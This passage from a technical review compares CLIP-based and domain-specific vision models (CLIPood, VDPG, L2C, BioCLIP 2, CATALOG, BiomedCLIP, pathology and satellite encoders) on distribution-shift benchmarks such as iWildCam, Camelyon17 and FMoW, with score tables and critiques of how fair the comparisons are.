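*CLIPood* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared learned prompts with full fine-tuning and with its own method, also called CLIPood. All models in the next table use CLIP ViT-B/16. On ImageNet, they were trained on 16 images per class. Each of the other datasets contains several kinds of images or locations, and the models were trained on all but one kind or location and tested on the one left out. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome has pictures of household objects. The prompt scores on these datasets come from Domain Prompt Learning, which generates a prompt for each new domain from its images.

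| OOD test, accuracy | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | Learned prompts | CLIPood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average of four shifted sets | 57.2% | 57.6% | 59.3% (CoOp), 59.9% (CoCoOp) | 60.4% |
| PACS | 96.2% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| OfficeHome | 82.0% | 83.3% | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| DomainNet | 57.5% | 59.9% | 56.7% | 63.5% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 33.4% | 60.9% | 52.6% | 60.4% |

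Learned prompts beat full fine-tuning by one or two points on the ImageNet sets, PACS and OfficeHome, but trail it by eight points on camera traps. Shu and colleagues took the Domain Prompt Learning scores from the paper that introduced the method, so differences in training details may account for some of the gap.

Prompts will probably do poorly on satellite images as well. CoOp changes only the sentence embeddings, so its classifier is still linear in the frozen image embeddings. A linear probe can represent any such classifier, and on FMoW linear probes fall far short of full fine-tuning. CoOp might use a small training set more efficiently than a probe, but it cannot add features that the image encoder lacks.

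The frozen features seem good enough for a small classifier on tissue images, so prompts are more likely to work there. Shu and colleagues did not test tissue images. Their 11 datasets for testing on new classes include EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but in the main results they report only the average across all 11.

Shu and colleagues trained on half of the classes in each of those 11 datasets and tested on the other half. CoOp's accuracy on the new classes was 63.2%, compared with 74.2% for zero-shot CLIP, because its learned vectors had become too specific to the training classes. CoCoOp reached 71.7%. Lower accuracy on new classes could matter for camera traps, which may photograph species absent from the training set.

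CLIPood itself is a full fine-tuning method, since it trains the whole image encoder on labelled images and freezes only the text encoder. Its loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,u\cdot v_y/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\,(u\cdot v_c+\lambda(1-v_y\cdot v_c))/\tau}}$$

where $u$ is the image embedding, $y$ is the correct class, $\tau$ is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The added term is a margin that grows with the distance in meaning between two classes. If the sentence for impala has a similarity of 0.9 to the one for gazelle and 0.6 to the one for truck, training demands a lead of 0.03 over gazelle and 0.12 over truck. CLIPood also averages the weights from every step of training, with the largest weights at the beginning and the end. The first and last 5% of steps each get about 14% of the total weight.

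On camera traps, CLIPood does no better than full fine-tuning, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that it adds almost nothing on iWildCam. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, CLIPood, may help little where zero-shot performance is extremely poor.

### Adapting to a new site from unlabelled images

A new camera produces unlabelled photographs as soon as someone switches it on. In few-shot test-time domain adaptation, a model trains on labelled images from many sources and then adjusts to each new source using a handful of unlabelled images. Chi, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation*, built a system of this kind called VDPG on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. At a new camera it works as follows:

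1. CLIP computes features for a few unlabelled photographs.
2. An attention layer uses these features to select and combine information from a bank of vectors learned during training. The result is a domain prompt, a set of vectors that describes the camera.
3. For every later photograph from that camera, a small network combines the prompt with the photograph's CLIP features and predicts the class.

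No weights change at the new camera. Training simulates this situation by picking one source at a time, computing a prompt from some of its images and measuring the loss on others. An extra loss makes prompts similar within a source and different between sources, whatever species the images show. VDPG needs only CLIP's output, so it could also run on a model that a company offers without releasing the weights.

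VDPG cannot use information that CLIP's features leave out, so L2C, a later system by Chi and colleagues, adds a side network that trains directly on the images. A weighting step directs this network toward what CLIP's output lacks, and L2C adds the result to CLIP's features. L2C also uses 16 unlabelled images to adapt the sentence embeddings to the new source.

The table compares these systems on the official OOD test sets. The linear probe and full fine-tuning scores come from Goyal and colleagues, and the rest from Chi and colleagues' comparison. MABN is a convolutional network that adapts its normalisation layers to the new source.

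| Method | Model | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst-region accuracy | Camelyon17, accuracy | PovertyMap, lower correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MABN | Convolutional network | 38.3 | 36.6% | 92.4% | 0.56 |
| Linear probe | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 31.1 | 30.5% | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 35.0 | 39.2% | – | – |
| VDPG | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 30.1 | 37.8% | 93.2% | 0.38 |
| L2C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 35.2 | 40.9% | 94.2% | 0.50 |
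| FLYP | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.9 | 46.0% | – | – |
| VDPG | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.5 | 46.4% | 96.0% | 0.51 |
| L2C | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.6 | 46.7% | 96.1% | 0.56 |

On iWildCam with ViT-B/16, VDPG does no better than a linear probe, and L2C roughly matches full fine-tuning. With ViT-L/14, VDPG and L2C both clearly beat FLYP on iWildCam, but DRM scores 49.2 with the same network and no images from the new cameras. On Camelyon17, the frozen CLIP systems do very well, although MABN comes within a few points of them without CLIP.

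Most of L2C's gain over zero-shot CLIP comes from labelled training, and a smaller part comes from adaptation. With ViT-B/16, the version without a domain prompt scores 33.2 on iWildCam and 36.0% on FMoW. Adding the prompt and training on one source at a time raises these scores to 35.2 and 40.9%. The prompt brings no gain when each training batch mixes images from all sources.

L2C also trains far more parameters than a prompt or an adapter has. Its side network has one layer for Camelyon17, three for iWildCam and six for FMoW. In total, L2C trains 13.8 million parameters for Camelyon17, 27.9 million for iWildCam and 49.2 million for FMoW, the last of which is more than half the size of the frozen ViT-B/16 encoder. VDPG trains 32.1 million.

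### When it is better to train less

Training less works best when CLIP can already recognize the classes. In Singh and colleagues' tests, zero-shot CLIP gets 57.4% on ImageNet's shifted test sets. Replacing its sentence embeddings with a new classifier, trained on CLIP's features with 1 to 13 images per class, lowers accuracy to an average of 27.5%. The same replacement raises accuracy on iWildCam and Camelyon17, because the sentence embeddings work poorly there.

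Full fine-tuning can beat a linear probe even when labelled images are scarce. With 3% of FMoW, about 2,300 images, fully fine-tuning CLIP beats a linear probe by 7.1 points on OOD images, which fits the evidence that CLIP's features for satellite images are incomplete. On iWildCam, the better method depends on the pretrained model. Fine-tuning is better for CLIP from 3% of the training data upward, but a linear probe is better for Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' vision-only model until it has somewhere between 10% and 30% of the data.

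Among the WILDS datasets, Camelyon17 is the clearest case where limited training helps. A classifier trained on frozen DINO features from 3,000 patches gets 86.4% accuracy at the new hospital, while fine-tuning all of DINO's weights on 302,436 patches gets 81.8%. The classifier's accuracy also falls, to 82.7%, when its training set grows to 30,000 patches. This fits Teney and colleagues' finding that longer training on the original hospitals can lower accuracy at a new one. But the advantage of limited training depends on the method, since LP-FT, which trains the classifier before fine-tuning all the weights, reaches 90.4% with DINO on all the patches.

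Weak fine-tuning baselines can make freezing the encoder look better than it is. Chi, Gu and colleagues chose to freeze CLIP partly because ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on DomainNet. Their later L2C paper lists 44.4% for the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and 57.1% for zero-shot CLIP. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model and got 59.9% on DomainNet after initialising the final layer with sentence embeddings, so fine-tuning can lower or raise accuracy depending on how it is done. Their own fine-tuning method, CLIPood, reaches 63.5%, compared with 61.2% for L2C, which keeps the encoder frozen.

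## Models trained on images of living things

The fine-tuning methods described so far start from a network pretrained on web images or ImageNet. In *BioCLIP*, Stevens, Wu and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 on TreeOfLife-10M, a collection of 10.4 million images of organisms that they assembled from public catalogues. About 6.6 million images come from the Encyclopedia of Life, 2.7 million come from the citizen-science site iNaturalist, and 1.1 million are laboratory photographs of insects. The images cover 454,103 taxa (named groups of organisms such as species and genera). The resulting model, BioCLIP, has the same architecture as CLIP and learned with the same contrastive loss, so people can use it in the same way.

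### Captions that spell out the taxonomy

Catalogues supply labels but few captions, so Stevens and colleagues turned the labels into captions. For a black-billed magpie, the caption can be the common name, the scientific name (*Pica hudsonia*) or the full biological classification, "Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Corvidae Pica hudsonia". It can also combine the common name with either of the other two. At each training step, the code picks one of the five forms at random for each image.

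The full taxonomic path should help with species the model has never seen. Suppose the training images include margays but no ocelots. The common names don't show that the two species are related, but their paths are identical from "Animalia" down to the genus *Leopardus* and differ only in the last word. CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so it processes the shared part identically for both. The embedding for the ocelot's path should therefore lie close to the margay's, and photographs of small spotted cats should lie close to both. A classifier with one output per species would have no output for the ocelot.

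Stevens and colleagues tested this on Rare Species, which has 30 images of each of 400 threatened and near-threatened species from the Red List. They removed all 400 species from the training data. To compare the caption forms, they also trained smaller models on a random tenth of TreeOfLife-10M, about a million images.

| Training images | Caption form in training | Class names in testing | Accuracy on Rare Species |
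|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Common name | Common name | 24.9% |
| 1 million | Scientific name | Scientific name | 22.3% |
| 1 million | Full path | Full path | 26.6% |
| 1 million | Scientific and common name | Scientific and common name | 28.0% |
| 1 million | Full path and common name | Full path and common name | 30.4% |
| 10.4 million (BioCLIP) | All five forms at random | Full path and common name | 38.0% |
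| 10.4 million (BioCLIP) | All five forms at random | Common name | 31.6% |
| None (original CLIP) | – | Common name | 31.8% |

Replacing the scientific name with the full taxonomic path adds 4.3 points, or 2.4 points if the caption also includes the common name. The last two rows are better evidence for the mechanism, because with common names BioCLIP does no better on these species than the CLIP model it started from. Its advantage therefore depends on having taxonomic names at test time. The species are "unseen" only in that TreeOfLife-10M lacks them. The original CLIP recognizes nearly a third of the images, so its web training data probably included many of these species.

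The variety of species in the training data matters more than the number of images. When Stevens and colleagues trained only on the 2.7 million iNaturalist images, which cover 10,000 species, accuracy on Rare Species was 21.3%, ten points below the original CLIP. A model they trained on one million images drawn from the whole collection, with all five caption forms, reached 30.9%.

The models trained on the million-image sample were also tested on ten biological datasets with one labelled example per class. The model trained with the contrastive loss averaged 44.7%, and the one trained with ordinary cross-entropy averaged 16.5%. Predicting every rank from kingdom to species as a separate task raised the cross-entropy score only to 19.3%. The original CLIP averages 33.6% on the same tests, so both cross-entropy models did worse than CLIP with no further training. The contrastive model's lead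 over them may be due as much to how badly they trained as to the benefit of taxonomic captions.

iWildCam tests whether a model recognizes familiar species at new cameras, which is a different problem from recognizing new species. A taxonomic path contains no information about vegetation, lighting or camera angle, so there is little reason to expect it to improve robustness to those changes.

### BioCLIP 2

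*BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) kept the first BioCLIP's taxonomic captions and contrastive loss but used far more data and a larger network. Its dataset, TreeOfLife-200M, has 214 million images of 952,257 taxa. Most come through the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which supplied about 151 million citizen-science photographs, 51.8 million images of museum specimens and 617,800 camera-trap images. Camera-trap images make up only about 0.3% of the dataset, though the first BioCLIP's three sources may have supplied even fewer such images.

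BioCLIP 2 is a ViT-L/14 that takes images 224 pixels wide. Gu and colleagues started from a CLIP model that OpenCLIP trained on two billion web image-text pairs, and trained it for 30 more epochs. To limit forgetting, they mixed 26 million of the original web pairs into the training, a technique called replay. The web images pass through a separate final projection layer because a shared one lowered accuracy on Rare Species. Training took ten days on 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

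### Scores on five camera-trap datasets

Gu and colleagues also built IDLE-OO Camera Traps, a benchmark that uses five datasets from LILA BC, a public library of conservation images. They chose datasets that label each image individually, to avoid frames labelled with an animal that has already left, and sampled the same number of images for each class. The table gives zero-shot accuracy. The CLIP model is the ViT-L/14 that BioCLIP 2 started from, and SigLIP is also a ViT-L.

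| Dataset | Random guessing | CLIP | SigLIP | BioCLIP | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert Lion Conservation | 3.1% | 35.2% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 58.8% |
| ENA24 | 5.0% | 38.2% | 41.0% | 42.5% | 68.5% |
| Island Conservation | 3.0% | 27.1% | 28.1% | 18.4% | 42.6% |
| Orinoquía | 3.6% | 25.6% | 31.9% | 27.1% | 47.9% |
| Ohio Small Animals | 2.6% | 21.6% | 20.5% | 23.1% | 51.5% |
| Average | 3.5% | 29.5% | 33.7% | 31.7% | 53.9% |

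BioCLIP 2 leads on every dataset, but the choice of class names probably exaggerates its lead over CLIP. The benchmark uses common names for Island Conservation and scientific names for the other four datasets. Stevens and colleagues had found that CLIP works best with common names, which appear far more often on the web than scientific ones. BioCLIP 2's lead over CLIP is 15.5 points on Island Conservation and between 22 and 30 points on the other datasets. The first BioCLIP also beats CLIP on those four, but loses to it by nearly nine points on Island Conservation. A fairer comparison would use the type of name that works best for each model.

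Results with a few labelled images are less sensitive to names, because the classifier learns from the images:

| Average accuracy over the five datasets | Zero-shot | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 29.5% | 36.0% | 53.9% |
| SigLIP | 33.7% | 37.8% | 56.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | – | 47.7% | 66.8% |
| BioCLIP | 31.7% | 35.0% | 54.3% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 53.9% | 48.1% | 67.7% |

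BioCLIP 2 leads CLIP by 24 points zero-shot, 12 points with one labeled image per class, and 14 with five. About half of its zero-shot lead therefore seems to come from training on the animals' names, and the rest from better image features. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or species labels, comes within a point of BioCLIP 2. With five labeled photographs of each species, BioCLIP 2's pretraining on 214 million images of organisms adds almost nothing over DINOv2 on this benchmark.

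*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) found the same pattern in zero-shot accuracy, which averaged 84.3% for BioCLIP 2 and 72.3% for CLIP at the camera sites.

### What comes from the data and what from the larger network

BioCLIP 2 beats the first BioCLIP by 22 points on camera traps, but it has a larger network, started from different weights and was trained on 20 times as many images. CLIP ViT-L/14 has the same architecture as BioCLIP 2 and supplied its starting weights, so BioCLIP 2's 24-point gain over it comes entirely from further training, mostly on images of organisms.

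For two other test sets, intermediate models show the effect of each change. NABirds is a set of photographs of North American birds.

| Model | Training images of organisms | NABirds | Rare Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| BioCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 10 million | 58.8% | 37.1% |
| ViT-L/14 without replay | 10 million | 68.9% | 46.1% |
| ViT-L/14 with replay | 10 million | 71.2% | 47.2% |
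| BioCLIP 2, ViT-L/14 | 214 million | 74.9% | 76.8% |

The larger network and its starting weights add 10.1 points on NABirds and 9.0 on Rare Species, with the number of organism images unchanged. Increasing the number of images from 10 million to 214 million adds only 3.7 points on NABirds but 29.6 on Rare Species. CLIP already recognizes common North American birds fairly well, so more images improve accuracy less on NABirds.

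BioCLIP 2 had probably trained on other photographs of most of the 400 species in Rare Species. Its training set, TreeOfLife-200M, covers 77% of threatened species, and Gu and colleagues describe removing copies of the test images but not the species themselves. For this model, the test is therefore closer to ordinary species recognition, and the large gain does not show that it recognizes unseen species better.

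Training on more images of organisms does not always improve camera-trap scores. BioTrove-CLIP, another model based on OpenAI's CLIP, was trained on iNaturalist photographs. It averages 10.7% zero-shot on the five camera-trap datasets, compared with CLIP's 29.5%. Gu and colleagues credit their own gains to a wider range of species and image types. They may be right that the camera-trap images helped, but testing this would require training the same model without them. Some of the gain could also come from overlap between training and test images, because the search for near-copies did not cover camera-trap photographs.

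### BioCLIP's image features without class names

In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, Vyskočil and Picek (2024) tested the first BioCLIP without text. They embedded the labelled training images of a camera-trap dataset, then gave each new photograph the label of the most similar training image. On Caltech Camera Traps-20, which other papers call Terra Incognita, BioCLIP's features reached 60.5% accuracy. DINOv2's reached 67.8% with a network of the same size and 74.4% with a much larger one. On a Central European collection, BioCLIP scored 70.1% and the same-sized DINOv2 scored 81.5%. On three African datasets where every test camera was new, BioCLIP scored 7 to 24 points below the large DINOv2.

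The first BioCLIP's features are worse than DINOv2's for matching camera-trap images, even though it trained on far more images of organisms than CLIP's web collection probably labels by species. Class names alone therefore don't explain its weakness on camera traps.

Cropping images to the animal greatly improved fine-tuned classifiers, especially at new cameras. Vyskočil and Picek cropped the images with MegaDetector, a network that finds animals, people and vehicles in camera-trap images, and fine-tuned three classifiers on the crops. At new cameras in the Caltech data, accuracy rose from 53–60% to 75–77%. At known cameras, it rose only from about 85% to 89%. Cropping removes most of the background and enlarges the animal. This addresses two suspected causes of CLIP's weak scores on iWildCam, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

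### Adding descriptions of the animal in the picture

CATALOG and WildIng, two related models for camera traps, add a written description of each photograph. The idea is that "a grey animal with a ringed tail" fits a raccoon in any habitat, while the image embedding may also carry information about the background. *CATALOG* classifies a photograph in these steps:

1. MegaDetector crops the animal out of the frame.
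2. A frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 turns the crop into an image embedding $v$.
3. LLaVA, a multimodal language model, writes a description of the crop. BERT, an older text encoder, turns the description into a vector, and a small trained network maps that vector to an embedding $l$ of the same length as CLIP's.
4. For each class $c$, the average of several CLIP text embeddings gives $t_c$. The texts are descriptions from ChatGPT and templates such as "a photo captured by a camera trap of a raccoon".
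5. The model predicts the class with the highest score

$$S_c=\alpha\cos(v,t_c)+(1-\alpha)\cos(l,t_c)$$

In an invented example, a dark photograph of a raccoon has an image similarity of 0.25 to opossum and 0.24 to raccoon, so the image alone would be classified as an opossum. LLaVA's description of the photograph has a similarity of 0.45 to opossum and 0.60 to raccoon. With CATALOG's $\alpha$ of 0.6, which gives the image a weight of 0.6 and the description 0.4, the combined scores are 0.33 for opossum and 0.38 for raccoon, so adding the description corrects the error.

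*WildIng* replaces CLIP and BERT with Long-CLIP, drops the templates and sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. Both papers train only the small network, using 230,971 crops of 46 classes from Snapshot Serengeti, a Tanzanian camera-trap project. They then test the models on Terra Incognita, whose photographs come from the southwestern United States. "Known" cameras are those that also appear in Terra Incognita's training set, which none of these models used.

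| Model, accuracy on Terra Incognita | Further training | Known cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 32.2% | 26.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| Long-CLIP | Detailed captions | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| BioCLIP | TreeOfLife-10M | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| CLIP with an adapter | Snapshot Serengeti | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| WildCLIP-LwF | Snapshot Serengeti | 43.7% | 40.2% |
| CATALOG | Snapshot Serengeti | 48.6% | 41.9% |
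| WildIng | Snapshot Serengeti | 50.1% ± 2.4 | 40.0% ± 1.9 |

The ten-point gap between WildIng's two scores reflects differences between the two sets of photographs rather than the effect of moving to new cameras, since every American camera is new to a model trained in Tanzania. CLIP, without any further training, has a smaller gap in the same direction.

WildIng beats Long-CLIP, the model it is built on, by 7.7 points at known cameras but by only 2.4 at new ones, little more than the standard deviation over WildIng's 100 training runs. WildCLIP-LwF, a CLIP model fine-tuned on Serengeti images with a penalty against forgetting, does as well as WildIng at new cameras. *CATALOG* reports 36.2% for WildCLIP-LwF at those cameras, four points lower than *WildIng* reports for the same model, so small differences between these models mean little.

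Adding LLaVA's descriptions raises accuracy at new cameras from 34.7% to 41.9% in CATALOG, but only from 39.1% to 40.0% in WildIng. Using Llama instead of ChatGPT to describe the classes lowers WildIng's accuracy to 28.8% at known cameras and 21.3% at new ones, far below Long-CLIP alone. These comparisons used Terra Incognita itself, so the paper's final score is probably a little too high.

The adapter, trained on African animals, reaches 84.8% on new photographs from Snapshot Serengeti. But that training lowers its score at the new American cameras, where it does less than half as well as the CLIP model it was meant to improve.

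BioCLIP does worst of the models without Serengeti training, 18 points below CLIP at known cameras and 20 below at new ones. The gap narrows to 2.4 and 5.6 points when both models get adapters trained on Terra Incognita images, so much of BioCLIP's zero-shot deficit probably comes from trouble matching images to class names. Terra Incognita images help far more than written descriptions do. After training on 12,313 crops from the dataset, WildCLIP without the penalty against forgetting reaches 91.7% at known cameras and 84.5% at new ones.

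### Why the scores do not carry over to iWildCam

Neither BioCLIP paper reports a score on iWildCam, and a literature search found none elsewhere, though one may exist. The results above are a poor substitute because their test sets are easier. Random guessing is 2.6% to 5.0% accurate on the IDLE-OO datasets, which implies that each has roughly 20 to 40 classes, compared with 182 in iWildCam. IDLE-OO also doesn't deliberately include empty frames, whereas about 35% of iWildCam's images are empty.

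Macro F1 depends heavily on whether a test set has equal numbers of images per class. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of ocelots and mistakes 1% of all other images for ocelots. On a test set with 30 species and 100 images of each, it labels 80 ocelots correctly and mislabels 29 other images as ocelots, so its F1 score for ocelots is 0.77. On a set the size of iWildCam's OOD test set, with 42,791 images of which 10 show ocelots, it finds 8 ocelots and mislabels about 428 other images, so its F1 score falls to 0.04 even though its error rates are the same.

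A model could therefore double CLIP's accuracy on IDLE-OO and still have a low macro F1 on iWildCam. A useful test would compare BioCLIP 2 with the CLIP ViT-L/14 it started from on the official iWildCam split, both zero-shot and after the same fine-tuning. Adding DINOv2 to the comparison would show whether training on species labels helps once a project has its own labelled images.

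## Models trained on medical or satellite images

*BiomedCLIP* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained an image-text model for medicine on millions of captioned images from medical journals. BioCLIP's developers, by contrast, had to turn catalogue labels into captions.

### How BiomedCLIP differs from CLIP

Zhang and colleagues extracted the figures and captions from 4.4 million open-access articles in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers. The resulting collection, PMC-15M, has 15.3 million image-caption pairs. It includes X-rays, brain scans and stained tissue, along with many charts and diagrams. About half the images are composite figures, in which several panels share one caption.

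BiomedCLIP keeps CLIP's contrastive loss but changes other parts of the recipe:

- The text encoder starts from PubMedBERT, a language model already trained on biomedical papers, instead of from random weights.
- The text encoder processes up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 77, which is enough for 90% of the captions.
- The image encoder, a ViT-B/16, starts from ImageNet weights.
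- Each batch has about 4,000 pairs instead of 32,768. Larger batches improved caption matching but not classification.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ranks an image's own caption first among the validation captions. In short training runs, PubMedBERT raised this from 64.5% to 69.0%, and the longer text limit raised it to 73.5%. Training on the new data helped far more than these changes. The original CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.8%. Further training on PMC-15M, with the old text encoder and 77-token limit, raised its score to 81.6%, and the full BiomedCLIP recipe reached 82.9%.

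Specialised data can also be too narrow. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on 80,000 radiology images, is worse than the original CLIP at matching images to captions from PMC-15M.

On PatchCamelyon, a collection of lymph-node patches, BiomedCLIP has a zero-shot accuracy of 73.4%. Goyal and colleagues got 56.5% for CLIP ViT-B/16, though with different prompts. Training BiomedCLIP on images 384 pixels wide instead of 224 lowered its accuracy to 67.2%, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because enlarging the 96-pixel patches adds noise. BiomedCLIP's zero-shot accuracy is well below the 89.1% that Goyal and colleagues got by fully fine-tuning general CLIP on PatchCamelyon.

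### Models trained on pathology slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue, which hospitals increasingly scan into very large digital images. Models for this work either learn from captions, as CLIP does, or from the scans alone:

| Model | Training data | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| PLIP | About 208,000 image-text pairs, mostly from Twitter | Further training of CLIP |
| CONCH | 1.17 million image-caption pairs from PubMed and other sources | Contrastive loss, plus learning to write the caption |
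| UNI | More than 100,000 slides | DINOv2 |
| UNI 2 | More than 200 million patches from over 350,000 slides | DINOv2 |
| Virchow2 | 1.7 billion patches from 3.1 million slides | A version of DINOv2 adapted to tissue |

According to *A New Era in Computational Pathology* (2024), CONCH's text encoder also had specialised training on 550,000 pathology reports and over 400,000 research abstracts before it was trained on any image-caption pairs.

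UNI and Virchow2 are trained without text, so they cannot compare an image with a class name and have no zero-shot scores. Both use DINOv2, which trains one copy of a network to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy when the two are given different crops of the same image. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023), which introduced UNI, used DINOv2 because its features work well without further fine-tuning.

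### Why Camelyon17 is a better test of shift than PatchCamelyon

Unlike Camelyon17, PatchCamelyon does not hold out a hospital for testing, and Koh and colleagues note that its slides come from only two hospitals. A PatchCamelyon score therefore measures how well a model recognises tumours on slides from hospitals in the training data.

Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, compared eight pretrained models on both datasets by training a linear probe on each model's frozen features. Koyun developed none of the models. On Camelyon17, Koyun drew 20,000 patches from each hospital, half of them with tumour, then trained on one hospital and tested on another, for all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. The scores are AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random healthy patch. Guessing gives 0.5.

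| Model | PatchCamelyon, 2,620 training patches | PatchCamelyon, 262,144 training patches | Camelyon17, new hospital, average over training sets of 140 to 14,000 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.881 | 0.917 | 0.849 |
| PLIP | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.966 |
| CONCH | 0.955 | 0.966 | 0.984 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| Virchow2 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.995 |

The models rank in almost the same order throughout, but the gap between general and specialised models is wider at new hospitals. CLIP ranks a healthy patch above a tumour patch in 8.3% of pairs on PatchCamelyon and 15.1% on Camelyon17, while Virchow2 does so in 1.4% and 0.5%. The true gap on PatchCamelyon may be even smaller, because Koyun normalised CLIP's images there with ImageNet's colour statistics instead of CLIP's own.

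Virchow2 has 632 million parameters, several times as many as the smallest models in the comparison, so its lead may come partly from size. PLIP shows the effect of pathology training more clearly, because it is CLIP trained further on about 208,000 pathology images with text. The two networks are probably the same size, since their embeddings have the same length in Koyun's tests. The further training reduced the share of misranked pairs at new hospitals from 15.1% to 3.4%.

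Zhang and colleagues found that PLIP did poorly on PatchCamelyon zero-shot, and they suspect the reason is that people seldom post lymph-node slides on social media. But Koyun's linear probe on PLIP's image features separated tumour from healthy tissue well, so the zero-shot failure probably comes from matching the images to the class names.

Pathology training also reduces the number of labels needed. *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* (2025), which introduced a competing model, reports that a classifier on UNI 2's features scores 88.5% on PatchCamelyon with ten labelled patches per class and 95.1% with the full training set. The score with ten per class nearly matches that of fully fine-tuned CLIP. Goyal and colleagues' linear probe on CLIP scored only 67.0% with 32 patches per class.

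### Hospital and scanner signatures

Despite these high scores, pathology models still encode which hospital a slide came from. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found distinct hospital signatures in the models' embeddings. The signatures dominated the distances between embeddings, and adjusting the stain colours did not remove them. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) attributes such signatures to tissue processing and scanner hardware, which leave traces that corrections to the pixels cannot remove.

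*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten public models. According to the summary in the later benchmark *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the source hospital could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from the embeddings of all but one model. Misclassified patches tended to have embeddings close to those of patches of another type from the same hospital.

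That 2025 evaluation introduced a robustness index based on the patches closest to a given patch in the embedding space. The index is high if these neighbours share the patch's tissue type and low if they share only its hospital. Only Virchow2 scored above 1.0, the point at which tissue type influences the embeddings more than the hospital does. A later study of 20 models, also summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, found scores from 0.463 to 0.877 on a version of the index whose maximum appears to be 1. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69).

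A hospital signature in the embedding harms a classifier only if the classifier uses it. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease when one hospital supplies mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones. Koyun's classifiers could not learn this shortcut, because each was trained on equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches from a single hospital. The same encoders could give worse results if the classifiers were trained on data from several hospitals with different proportions of tumours.

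AUROC can also fail to show the harm a signature causes, because it does not depend on the cut-off for labelling a patch as tumour. If a new scanner raises every patch's tumour score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but the classifier may label every patch as tumour.

Koyun also measured calibration, how closely a classifier's predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. For the pathology models, adding labels from the training hospital nearly always improved calibration at the new hospital. For CLIP, these labels worsened calibration in 8 of the 20 hospital pairs.

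Further training can weaken the stain and scanner signatures. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the average robustness index of every model tested by between 0.05 and 0.37, with the largest gains on Camelyon slides. Most models ended near 0.9, and tissue types remained almost as well separated as before. The index measures embeddings, so a higher index does not guarantee a particular gain in accuracy at Camelyon17's test hospital.

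### Satellite image-text models

Satellite archives have plenty of images but few captions. Developers of satellite image-text models have found text in different places:

- RemoteCLIP is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 with further training on captioned satellite and aerial images.
- GeoRSCLIP uses RS5M, a collection of 5 million images that its creators filtered from general web datasets. *LHRS-Bot* (2024) criticises RS5M for giving too little geographical description.
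- SkyCLIP pairs satellite images with captions that fixed rules generate from open map data, such as the labelled buildings and roads at each location.

SkyCLIP's captions are the closest match to FMoW's categories, since maps often record what a building is used for. *SkyScript* (2023), which introduced SkyCLIP, tested it zero-shot on seven benchmark datasets, including FMoW with its original split, and reported better generalisation than general CLIP. These are the developers' own results, and they do not measure the shift between years and regions in the WILDS version of FMoW.

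Training on specialised captions can also worsen a model's image features. *WildSAT* (2024) tested satellite versions of CLIP ViT-B/16 that did well zero-shot and found that linear probes on their features scored below probes on the original CLIP. PLIP's result was the reverse, so zero-shot and linear-probe scores need to be kept separate.

### Satellite models without text, and their FMoW scores

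SatMAE learns from satellite images alone, using masked autoencoding (MAE), which hides most of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them. Scale-MAE adds information about how much ground each pixel covers, and SatDINO applies the original DINO method to satellite images. All three were trained on FMoW images without their labels. The satellite version of DINOv3 was trained on 493 million images from the satellite company Maxar. FMoW's images also come from Maxar satellites, so the two datasets may overlap.

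The table compares published FMoW scores for SatMAE and general CLIP models. The CLIP scores come from Goyal and colleagues (ViT-B/16) and Wortsman and colleagues (ViT-L/14@336px). Like UNI, SatMAE has no zero-shot score.

| Model | Split and metric | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | WILDS ID, accuracy | 20.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| | WILDS OOD, worst-region accuracy | 18.7% | 30.5% | 39.2% |
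| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | WILDS ID, accuracy | 28.0% | – | 73.3% |
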